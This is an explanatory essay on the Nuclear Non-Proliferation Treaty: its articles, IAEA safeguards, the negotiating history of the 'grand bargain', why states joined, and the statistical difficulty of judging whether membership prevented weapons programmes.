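# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, the states that stayed outside it, and what a similar bargain for advanced AI would involve

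## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty say, and who belongs to it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. In May 2026 it had 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of the members' latest five-yearly meeting. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have nuclear weapons and joined under different terms from the others, which promised never to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and never joined. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and has since tested six nuclear devices.

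### Two classes of member

Most of the treaty depends on a definition that comes near its end, in Article IX. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. By the cut-off date five countries had passed the test: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. (Russia later took over the Soviet Union's place.)

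Because the definition refers to a past event, nothing that happens later can move a state from one class to the other. A country that explodes its first bomb in 1980 or 2030 remains a non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty's sense, however many warheads it builds. If Britain scrapped its whole arsenal, it would still be a nuclear-weapon state on the wording of Article IX.

### What the members promise

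The treaty has eleven articles and runs to only a few pages in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' online copy, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Six articles besides the definition matter for what follows.

Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, including close allies, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Because the ban on help covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, one nuclear-weapon state may still help another design its warheads. A 1958 change in American law had already allowed the United States to do this for Britain, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference volume for diplomats.

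In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states make a matching promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them. The promise also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot excuse an explosion by saying it was for a peaceful purpose such as digging a canal. That excuse was somewhat plausible in the 1960s, and in Article V the nuclear powers agreed to share the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* (2024) calls Article V "effectively obsolete". However, Article II does not define "manufacture", and the treaty never mentions enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that yield bomb material.

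Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Specialists call this full-scope safeguards. The article places no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states. Its second paragraph bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards. On that wording, the condition applies only to the material concerned, so a state outside the treaty could import a reactor under inspection and still run an uninspected plant of its own.

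Under Article IV, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect Articles I and II. They also commit to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with special regard to the needs of poorer regions. The article specifies no quantities, prices or suppliers, so it is hard to show that a government has broken it by refusing a particular sale.

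Article VI covers disarmament. Each party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. The article sets no timetable or ceiling on warheads and, unlike Article III, does not provide for inspectors. Governments still disagree about how much it requires beyond talking.

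Article X allows a party to leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and explain what those events are. The state itself judges whether they are grave enough. The article also called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should last, and on 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

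Governments that defend the treaty describe these promises as a trade, which commentators call the grand bargain. Most of the world gives up the bomb for good and lets inspectors verify that it has. In exchange, the states with advanced nuclear industries share the civilian benefits of the technology, and the five nuclear powers negotiate away their own arsenals. The inequality between the two classes of member is therefore meant to last only until the world is free of nuclear weapons. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (2026) lists disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use as the treaty's three "pillars". The South African Government's *International Relations and Cooporation participates in 11th Review Conference* (2026) calls the pillars interdependent, a view that carries some weight because South Africa dismantled its own bombs before it joined. In May 2026, the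 United Nations reported, its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin" and said the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other states would keep their promises whatever became of Article VI.

### Why civilian and military technology overlap

Sharing nuclear technology without spreading nuclear weapons is difficult because civilian and military programs do much of the same work. Reactors and fission bombs both use a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Both need material whose atoms split readily. Only two such materials, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, are in common use, and a civilian program can obtain either.

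Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a heavier variant that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, and most new plants do it by spinning uranium gas through a long series of centrifuges. Centrifuges can produce both the 3 to 5 per cent enriched fuel used in the most common type of power reactor and the more than 90 per cent enriched uranium that weapon designers prefer.

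Enriching uranium from 5 to 90 per cent also takes less work than it might seem. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, producing a kilogram at 13.5 per cent from natural uranium takes as much work as producing a kilogram at 90 per cent from uranium already at 13.5. A kilogram at 90 per cent contains as much uranium-235 as 6.7 kilograms at 13.5 per cent, so the plant has to do the first stage nearly seven times for each kilogram of the final product. On these figures, more than four-fifths of the total work is done before the uranium reaches 13.5 per cent. Inspectors therefore worry about stocks that are well short of weapon grade. The IAEA (2026), reporting on Iran, classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards.

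Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in any reactor that contains uranium-238, as some of those atoms absorb neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel until a chemical plant extracts it, a step called reprocessing. An operator can then put the plutonium into new reactor fuel or, if it is pure enough, into weapons. Purity depends largely on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. Fuel removed after two to six months yields fairly pure plutonium-239, while the longer stays that suit electricity companies let other, less useful isotopes build up. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors is typically less than 80 per cent plutonium-239, against 93 per cent or more in weapon-grade material. Low purity is not a firm barrier to use in weapons, since there are claims that devices have worked with much poorer plutonium, though with uncertain yields and more dangerous radiation. Some reactors produced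 both electricity and weapon plutonium from the start, including Calder Hall, Britain's first nuclear power station, which opened in 1956.

How much a power programme helps a country build a bomb depends on which of these plants it has. A country that buys ordinary reactors and their fuel abroad gains trained engineers and a store of used fuel, but it cannot produce bomb material without building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. A country that already has one of these plants has most of what it needs. Most economic analyses find that reprocessing is uneconomic, and few states do it, so a new reprocessing plant raises the question of what it is for. The purpose of an enrichment plant is harder to judge, because a country with many reactors has an ordinary commercial reason to want its own fuel supply.

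### What the IAEA does

The IAEA already existed when the treaty's drafters needed an inspector. It grew out of a December 1953 speech to the United Nations in which President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries with peaceful uses of the atom, and it began work in Vienna in July 1957. Its founders asked it to promote civilian nuclear energy, make sure that nobody diverted the material to other uses, and give early warning if somebody did.

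Safeguards work much like a financial audit. The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and how its plants are laid out, and reports changes as they occur. Inspectors visit a plant to check that it matches the reported design (design information verification). On later inspections they compare the operator's books with what is there. They count fuel assemblies, take measurements and samples, or use instruments to confirm that the used fuel in a cooling pond is really used fuel. A shortfall that the operator cannot explain is the warning sign. Seals and cameras help inspectors detect tampering between visits. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

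An audit of declared material will not by itself find a plant that the government never declared. Many states have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted 144 states with one in the spring of 2026. Even so, the IAEA gives its strongest assurance, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for only 75 states. It is still evaluating another 63 that have accepted both kinds of agreement, according to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). For most of the remaining states, the agency can vouch only for declared material.

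Safeguards are more limited in other countries. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. Their military plants are not covered. The five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors voluntarily, and in 2024 the IAEA based its findings for all five on a total of ten selected facilities, according to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, JAEA (2026). In the spring, three treaty members, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, still had no safeguards agreement in force. Guinea and Somalia have since brought agreements into force, which appears to leave only Equatorial Guinea without one.

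### Who is in and who is out

The figure of 191 parties includes North Korea. The IAEA (2025) counts parties by the formal instruments of membership that governments have deposited, and North Korea deposited its own in 1985. The Arms Control Association writes "190 (191 with North Korea)" and notes that there is no definitive legal opinion on whether the country is still a party, because of a dispute over the withdrawal notice it gave in 2003. In May 2026, North Korea's UN envoy, Kim Song, declared that the country would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever" (Blackburn, 2026).

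The total also includes two parties that are not full UN members, the Holy See and Palestine. Palestine is the latest state to join, in February 2015. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies mentions it only in a note to the entry for China. Four of the UN's 193 members have never joined: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan.

Unlike the other three, South Sudan shows no sign of wanting a bomb, and it appears to be outside the treaty because it has not finished the paperwork for joining. It became independent only in 2011, has no safeguards agreement and, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, is not a member of the IAEA. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Sudan* finds its conduct compatible with every prohibition in the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

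Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026). The institute put their combined stock at 12,241 warheads in January 2025, with the United States and Russia holding nearly 90 per cent. Only five of the nine are undisputed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| State | Position under the treaty | Ratified or acceded |
|---|---|---|
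| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 1970 |
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 1970 (as the Soviet Union) |
| Britain | Nuclear-weapon state | 1968 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 1992 |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 1992 |
| North Korea | Non-nuclear-weapon state that says it has left | 1985 |
| India | Outside | Never |
| Pakistan | Outside | Never |
| Israel | Outside | Never |

France and China stayed out for more than two decades but could still join as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested weapons before the cut-off date. Article IX lets any state join at any time, but India, Pakistan and Israel could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. According to the Arms Control Association, they would first have to dismantle their weapons and put their nuclear material under international safeguards. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in July 1991.

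The alternative would be to change the cut-off date, but Article VIII makes that close to impossible. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so any one of those five states or board members can block it.

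## How was the treaty negotiated, and was it a trade?

Ireland first proposed a treaty in 1958, ten years before the signing in July 1968. For much of that time, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how far NATO could share nuclear weapons with West Germany. Once they had settled that, other governments pressed them for the clauses on civilian technology and disarmament that make up the other side of the grand bargain. Historians still disagree about whether those clauses were necessary to secure the treaty or only a minor concession by the superpowers.

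### Atoms for Peace and the Irish proposal

The United States first tried to keep nuclear knowledge secret. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made its whole programme secret and, according to the Arms Control Association, effectively banned the release of sensitive data on industrial uses as well as weapons. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb three years later. In his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower proposed instead that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and other fissionable material to what became the IAEA, for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The shared stockpile never became important, but Congress loosened the secrecy law in 1954, and the United States went on to supply research reactors, fuel and training to friendly countries.

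American officials also hoped that the new agency would slow weapons programmes. Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, told colleagues that the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" such programmes in other countries, shortly before twelve governments met in Washington in February 1956 to negotiate the IAEA's statute. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich quotes him in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. She adds that when President Johnson's officials later claimed that every administration since the war had worked against the spread of nuclear weapons, they left out Atoms for Peace. Many scholars think Atoms for Peace did more to help the spread than to stop it.

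Meanwhile, Ireland had taken the question to the United Nations, and the General Assembly passed its resolution in December 1961. Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, describes the agreement Ireland had in mind as simple. It was roughly Articles I and II of the final treaty, without the later clauses on reactors and disarmament.

In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the thought that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In the mid-1960s, American intelligence agencies warned that as many as fifteen countries had reasons to build a bomb, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American documents.

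### How Washington and Moscow settled the German question

The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* explains that leaders in both blocs wanted to keep West Germany from getting its own bomb. Kennedy's officials hoped to do this through a NATO Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships that several allies would own and crew together. It would have given the West German government in Bonn a role in nuclear decisions without weapons of its own. Soviet leaders thought that role was far too large, and a treaty was unlikely while the plan was under consideration.

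Most European governments disliked the force as well, and by August 1965 it was fading. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had made the matter more urgent, since India and Japan might follow. Washington and Moscow then began submitting drafts to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, a Geneva forum they co-chaired. In November 1965, the General Assembly called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The committee's non-aligned members, which belonged to neither bloc, had sponsored the resolution and could now judge any superpower draft against it.

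The superpowers agreed on the ban on transfers in private. Documents listed in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2000) date a joint working group on the text to late summer 1966, and the two sides had settled the essentials by the end of the year. Article I bans transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out the Multilateral Force because a group of allies is also a recipient. The ban did not affect NATO's existing stockpile scheme, under which West German forces had delivery systems for American nuclear weapons and were trained to use them, while the United States kept custody of the weapons.

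Neither superpower wrote this understanding into the treaty. In January 1967 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the West German ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. According to the National Security Archive, American officials preferred not to say this too openly because they did not want to antagonize the Soviets by emphasizing weapons aimed at the Soviet bloc.

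### What the other governments asked for

In March 1967, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, how consultations with America's allies were going. Rostow replied that it was not easy to make signing up to "third-class nuclear status" politically acceptable. An official American history, released by the State Department (2018), has a chapter on nine "Problem Countries" in early 1968, five of which were American allies. The nine were Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia.

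The allies complained about their rank under the treaty and about how long it would last. Franz Josef Strauss, a leading figure on the right of the West German coalition, called it a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Chancellor Kiesinger said he could not bind younger Germans forever, and Italy's negotiator, Roberto Caracciolo, called a permanent treaty an iron corset and asked for a more flexible one, of steel. They won an initial term of twenty-five years. Australia's prime minister still thought that was too long to give up the nuclear option, when nobody could know how the region would develop.

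Inspection took longer to settle. The Soviet Union at first opposed any article on safeguards, then accepted one on condition that it covered Euratom, the European nuclear community, whose members all belonged to NATO. Euratom's members thought their own inspectors were enough. The compromise lets states make their agreement with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom could negotiate as a body and keep its inspectors. Industrial countries also feared that inspection would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage to American ones. In December 1967 Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspection as well.

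The demand for disarmament was harder to meet. The identical drafts that the superpowers submitted to the Geneva committee on 24 August 1967 had no article on disarmament. India, Sweden and others wanted the non-nuclear states to give up the bomb only as part of a package of specific measures, including a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union said that insisting on this would make a treaty impossible. India held to its position and refused to join, while Sweden conceded that listing particular measures would be "counterproductive".

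In September 1967, Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a compromise that committed the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith without obliging them to reach agreement. He called this an "imperfect obligation" and told the committee that demanding specific measures at once amounted to opposing the treaty altogether. The superpowers included a version of his wording in their January 1968 draft. Sweden then secured two small changes, specifying that the arms race should end "at an early date" and that the disarmament should be "nuclear".

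Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, also asked what would happen if a review of the treaty found that the promise had not been kept, and she tried to make lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty. The superpowers refused. A British brief for talks with West Germany had said that regular reviews would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones, but Harries points out that nobody had given them a way to act on the threat. Dissatisfied states got a conference every five years, where they could complain or withhold their agreement to the final document.

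States without a nuclear ally also worried about giving up the bomb while facing neighbours or great powers that had it. They wanted a binding promise of defence, or at least a promise that the nuclear powers would not use nuclear weapons against them. American officials debated a non-use promise among themselves, but the treaty did not include one. Instead, in March 1968, the three nuclear powers at the talks offered a Security Council resolution, which the Council adopted that June. It welcomed their intention to help any non-nuclear party that suffered or faced nuclear aggression, "in accordance with the Charter". The resolution did not commit them to any particular action, and all three held a veto in the Council.

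Brazil wanted the right to make its own nuclear explosives for civil engineering and saw the ban on them as an affront to its sovereignty. It obtained only Article V, which promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions with the treaty's non-nuclear members.

On 12 June 1968, the General Assembly voted to commend the treaty, with 95 members in favour. Brazil, Argentina and France abstained.

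### The promise of civilian technology

The drafting of Article IV shows most clearly how the superpowers responded to a demand for something in return. In 1967 Mexico proposed that parties able to do so should "have the duty to contribute" to other countries' peaceful nuclear development, according to a telegram in the State Department's *The Mexican Amendments*. Under the softer wording of the signed treaty, such parties "shall also co-operate in contributing". In other respects the final text is broader than Mexico's first proposal. Mexico's proposal covered the exchange of scientific and technological information, while Article IV also covers equipment and materials, and all parties undertake to "facilitate" the exchange. American diplomats tried to prevent Mexican amendments in the last weeks at the United Nations and only partly succeeded.

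Some officials saw the risk in a generous Article IV. As the treaty neared approval, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", the point just before it had a bomb, then withdraw and quickly build one. British officials worried that gas centrifuges might one day let a technically weak country enrich uranium in secret, and they considered whether the treaty would need revising. The Americans thought the technology was harder than it proved to be and preferred to rely on keeping it classified. This may partly explain why the treaty doesn't limit enrichment. Limits would also have lost votes among the states that Article IV was meant to please.

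### Was it a trade?

The historian Francis Gavin reports that the grand bargain is the standard account, at the treaty's review conferences, of why states signed (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *Forum, No. 8*, a collection of reviews). He finds this account too simple and doubts that either superpower took Articles IV and VI very seriously.

The drafting record gives good support to the standard account on disarmament. The superpowers' joint draft of August 1967 had no Article VI, but other governments had got it added by January 1968. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the article to non-nuclear states' fear "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", and finds that the superpowers' negotiators supported Mexico's proposals to win those states over. Harries thinks that getting enough signatures without the article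 would have been exceptionally difficult, and perhaps impossible. Still, the nuclear powers had refused every version that would have released the other states from their obligations if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. If this was a trade, the non-nuclear states had to meet their obligations at once, while the nuclear powers had no deadline for disarming.

The case that technology was offered in exchange for signing is weaker. Dane Swango, in a 2014 article on nuclear assistance and the design of the treaty, argues that Washington gave away little in Article IV. It had been exporting reactors and training since Atoms for Peace, and it continued to decide on assistance case by case according to "broader U.S. interests". He adds that help with reactors appealed most to countries that had no nuclear industry, while American officials worried about countries such as West Germany and Japan,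 which could build their own. He also points out that the United States did not make membership a condition of help, so countries had little reason to sign in order to get it.

Swango's reviewers in the collection by Gavin and colleagues read him somewhat differently. Eliza Gheorghe takes him to show that Article IV was hardly a concession. Jane Vaynman understands him to say that it was a concession that helped make the treaty viable, but a hollow one that few expected the Americans to honour. She also complains that he does not explain why Washington gave way to Mexico. The wording suggests an answer that fits her reading better. A government that meant to carry on as before had little to lose by promising to "facilitate" exchanges, but it had good reason to resist a "duty to contribute", which other states could later accuse it of breaching. Swango therefore explains very well why Article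 IV is so loose, but not why other governments fought over its words. That fight suggests that they expected some value from a legal right to civilian technology even without a guaranteed supply.

His argument also applies mainly to the second paragraph of Article IV, on exchange and assistance. The first paragraph, on the "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy without discrimination, mattered to industrial countries that wanted no aid and feared interference. West Germany could build a reactor without American help, but it needed assurance that the treaty would not be used as an excuse to stop it.

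Coe and Vaynman (2015) start from the superpowers' interests instead. Vaynman reviewed Swango, and is therefore a party to the dispute. Scholars had usually described the treaty either as a grand bargain or as a cartel, in which the strong impose terms on the weak, and the two political scientists combine these views in a mathematical model. At first, each superpower could gain by letting chosen allies have the bomb. Then France and China became nuclear powers and far more troublesome allies, and both Washington and Moscow concluded that new nuclear states were a nuisance even in their own camps. But neither could safely hold back its friends while the other armed its own, so they had to act together. They also had the means to coerce only a few countries. On this theory, the treaty works because most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they comply willingly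 and trust the superpowers to deal with the rest.

Much of the drafting history fits the theory. The superpowers agreed the ban on transfers first and in private, then presented identical drafts to everyone else. The theory also explains why Washington spent so much of 1967 and 1968 arguing with its own allies. Its weakest point is the motive it gives to Moscow. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article in Maddux and Macdonald, objects that the Soviet Union's main concern was Germany all along, and that the superpowers cooperated chiefly because each could now destroy the other and wanted a settled Europe. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The long quarrel over the Multilateral Force supports Nuti, but China's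 test and the German problem overlapped in time, so one cannot tell from the order of events how much each mattered.

Coe and Vaynman allow that there was a trade, but mainly among the non-nuclear states, each giving up the bomb in return for the same restraint by its neighbours. Harries described a similar view at a seminar reported by the VCDNP (2015), a research centre in Vienna, and placed himself between it and the belief that disarmament was a third of the deal. A trade among non-nuclear states explains better than Article IV does why a small country with no nuclear ambitions would sign. It is less helpful in explaining the conduct of India, which expected no such restraint from China, which the treaty would recognise as a nuclear power.

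America's allies were also negotiating over protection by American nuclear weapons, which the treaty's text does not mention. Japan discussed the terms of that protection with Washington while pressing the superpowers to commit themselves to disarmament. West Germany likewise called for disarmament and wanted a larger say in NATO's nuclear planning. For both governments, the security guarantee probably mattered more than Articles IV and VI together, and it depended on the United States keeping the arsenal that Article VI was meant to help abolish.

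## Why did nearly every state join, and did joining stop weapons programmes?

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states ratified the treaty in less than two years, which brought it into force. Many other governments waited longer. Most of them did not want a bomb, but those that did, or might, tended to join late and often wanted something before they would join. The order in which states joined gives some clues about their reasons, but it also makes it hard to tell whether membership has stopped any of them from building a bomb.

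### Who joined when

A government that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join, but it takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies. States that missed the signing period accede instead, which has the same effect as ratifying. The gap between signing and ratifying was often long.

| Period | Some of the states that became parties |
|---|---|
| 1968–1970 | Ireland, Mexico, Canada, Sweden, the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe, Iraq, Iran, Taiwan |
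| 1973–1977 | Australia, South Korea, West Germany, Italy, Libya, Japan, Switzerland |
| 1979–1988 | Indonesia, Turkey, Egypt, North Korea, Spain, Saudi Arabia |
| 1991–1995 | South Africa, China, France, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Algeria, Argentina |
| 1998–2015 | Brazil, Cuba, Montenegro, Palestine |

Ireland ratified on the day the treaty opened for signature. Several of the industrial countries that had complained most about the terms waited until the mid-1970s. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified together on 2 May 1975, after Euratom had reached its own inspection agreement with the IAEA and three days before the first review conference opened. The timing helped because India's nuclear explosion a year earlier had led some officials to ask whether the treaty was dead.

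About ninety states were parties by then. The number had nearly doubled by May 1995, when the parties extended the treaty. Part of the increase came from new states formed in the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

*Leaders and Laggards*, a 2004 working paper by the political scientists Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, stresses both security and economic concerns in explaining when and why countries sign. Either could lead a government to sign sooner or later. A country with a strong ally could more easily sign early, while one with a hostile neighbour had reason to wait. A country that hoped to import reactors might gain by joining, while one that made them might fear inspectors in its factories.

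### Civilian technology as an inducement

In the 1960s, a country could get American help with reactors without joining the treaty, so Swango doubts that Article IV persuaded many governments to sign. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 showed what a recipient could do with imported civilian technology. After that, most major suppliers helped only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, the most important of which was the treaty, according to Gibbons (2019) in *Supply to Deny*. She studied how particular governments decided whether to join, and concludes that the offer of technology was effective in persuading them. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, among others, joined partly to get nuclear technology from Western suppliers.

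Egypt signed in July 1968 but would not ratify while Israel stayed outside. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that from the 1960s Egypt asked first the Soviet Union and then China for help that could have led to a weapon, and that both refused. President Sadat made peace with Israel in 1979 and ratified the treaty in February 1981, hoping to import power reactors, even though Israel had still not joined. The prospect of reactors probably influenced the timing, but it is doubtful that Sadat would have ratified for their sake if he had still expected another war.

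Egypt did not get its power reactors in the 1980s, and it later turned to Russia for them. It has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Gibbons uses this case to warn that if suppliers that care less about non-proliferation offer better technology or easier terms, the United States and its allies lose their means of persuasion.

Case studies like these are good evidence that technology mattered to governments planning a nuclear programme, but they do not show how many other members cared about it. About half of today's members had joined by the spring of 1975, when suppliers had only begun to tighten their conditions, and many of those early members had no plans for a reactor.

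### Alliances and pressure

For Japan, technology was only one consideration. It signed in February 1970 but did not ratify until June 1976. Conservatives in the governing party did not want to close off the nuclear option, and the government held out for inspection terms as good as Euratom's. In August 1975, President Ford reaffirmed to Prime Minister Miki that the United States would defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the Japanese parliament approved the treaty the following spring. By Kroenig's dating, France had been helping Japan with reprocessing since 1971, so Japan had access to one of the most sensitive nuclear technologies five years before it ratified. It kept its reprocessing plant afterwards.

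An ally's protection makes it easier for a state to join the treaty, because a state that does not need a bomb loses little by renouncing it. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build nuclear weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a set of articles on nuclear posture and proliferation. In Kroenig's own estimates, the risk of acquiring the bomb is about four-fifths lower for states with a nuclear-armed ally in a defence pact. That result is barely statistically significant at the loosest conventional threshold, and it is not significant when he looks only at states that already had weapons programmes. These studies are about building weapons, so they support the link between guarantees and joining only indirectly.

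The superpowers also bribed some of their clients into signing and threatened others. South Korea was secretly exploring a bomb when it ratified in April 1975. It was trying to buy reactors from the United States and Canada, and both governments pressed it to join. It had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but gave up the purchase early in 1976 under American pressure.

In *Membership*, a chapter of his book on the treaty's success, Kaplow (2022) objects that American pressure does not explain why the rate of joining changed over time. He thinks governments were reluctant to give up the bomb until they believed others would do the same, and that they took reassurance from the number of members, the strength of inspection, the handling of violations and the record of cooperation. He illustrates this with archival evidence from Australia and Switzerland and tests it on data on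 when states joined.

Kaplow's explanation fits the complaints that governments made during the negotiations, many of them about their neighbours. However, he treats the size of the membership as one sign of effectiveness, and membership was bound to grow over time. This makes it hard to separate the effect of reassurance from that of anything else that changed steadily over those decades. Australia's ratification date also has a simpler explanation. Its voters elected a Labor government in December 1972, and the new government ratified the treaty within two months.

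Ukraine's accession involved pressure, money, technology and security. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine promised in May 1992 to join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, then hesitated. In January 1994 it agreed with the United States and Russia to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American financial help and promises about its security.

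On 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the treaty, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum and promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted a guarantee that somebody would defend it, but they promised only to go to the Security Council if someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons or used them against it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

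### States with little to give up

Most members never had to choose between the treaty and a bomb. Kroenig's data for 1945 to 2000 give a rough idea of how many did. He classes a country as industrially capable if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Among countries that had received no sensitive nuclear help from abroad, only 23 per cent of country-years (one country in one year) meet this test, and only 27 per cent involve a long-running rivalry with another state. Countries above the industrial threshold were about thirty times as likely to acquire the bomb as similar countries below it.

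A poor country at peace with its neighbours gave up little by joining the treaty. It renounced a weapon it could not make, and in return its neighbours made the same promise. Even a slight interest in nuclear medicine, or in pleasing Washington or Moscow, could be enough to persuade it to join. This probably explains more accessions than any other cause, though it has become less reliable over time. North Korea, a poor country, tested a bomb in 2006, and many more countries would pass Kroenig's test today than in 1970.

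A government that can build a bomb may also stop wanting one. South Africa had built six by the late 1980s, when it was fighting in Angola and few governments would deal with it. Then Cuban troops began to leave Angola, neighbouring Namibia became independent, and President F. W. de Klerk set out to end apartheid and the country's isolation. He ordered the bombs dismantled, and South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, though he did not reveal the bombs until March 1993. Western governments had pressed South Africa to join for years, but it would not do so while it felt threatened. Joining helped end its isolation, but it had already decided to disarm.

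Civilian technology, alliances and pressure therefore mattered most for the perhaps two or three dozen countries that had the industry to build a bomb and some reason to consider it. These countries also matter most in judging whether the treaty worked.

### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Treaty members have sought nuclear weapons far less often than non-members. This would be true even if the treaty had no effect, because the states least interested in weapons joined first.

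Suppose there are 100 states, and the treaty has no effect on which of them start weapons programmes. Eighty have little interest in the bomb, and two of these will start a programme. The other twenty are strongly interested, and ten of them will start one. If the eighty join the treaty at once and the twenty stay outside, 2.5 per cent of members will start programmes, compared with half of non-members. The treaty will appear to have cut the risk to a twentieth, even though it prevented no programmes.

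Now suppose that ten of the interested states join some years later, and that the treaty still has no effect.

| Group | States | Start a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest, joined at once | 80 | 2 |
| Strong interest, joined later | 10 | 5 |
| Strong interest, stayed outside | 10 | 5 |

Seven of the ninety members start programmes, or about 8 per cent, and the treaty still appears to have cut the risk to less than a sixth. Comparing only the strongly interested states correctly shows no effect, since five out of ten start programmes in each group. If only one of the ten late joiners had started a programme, the same comparison would suggest that the treaty had stopped four. In practice, nobody can be sure which states are strongly interested, because governments that want a bomb usually hide their interest.

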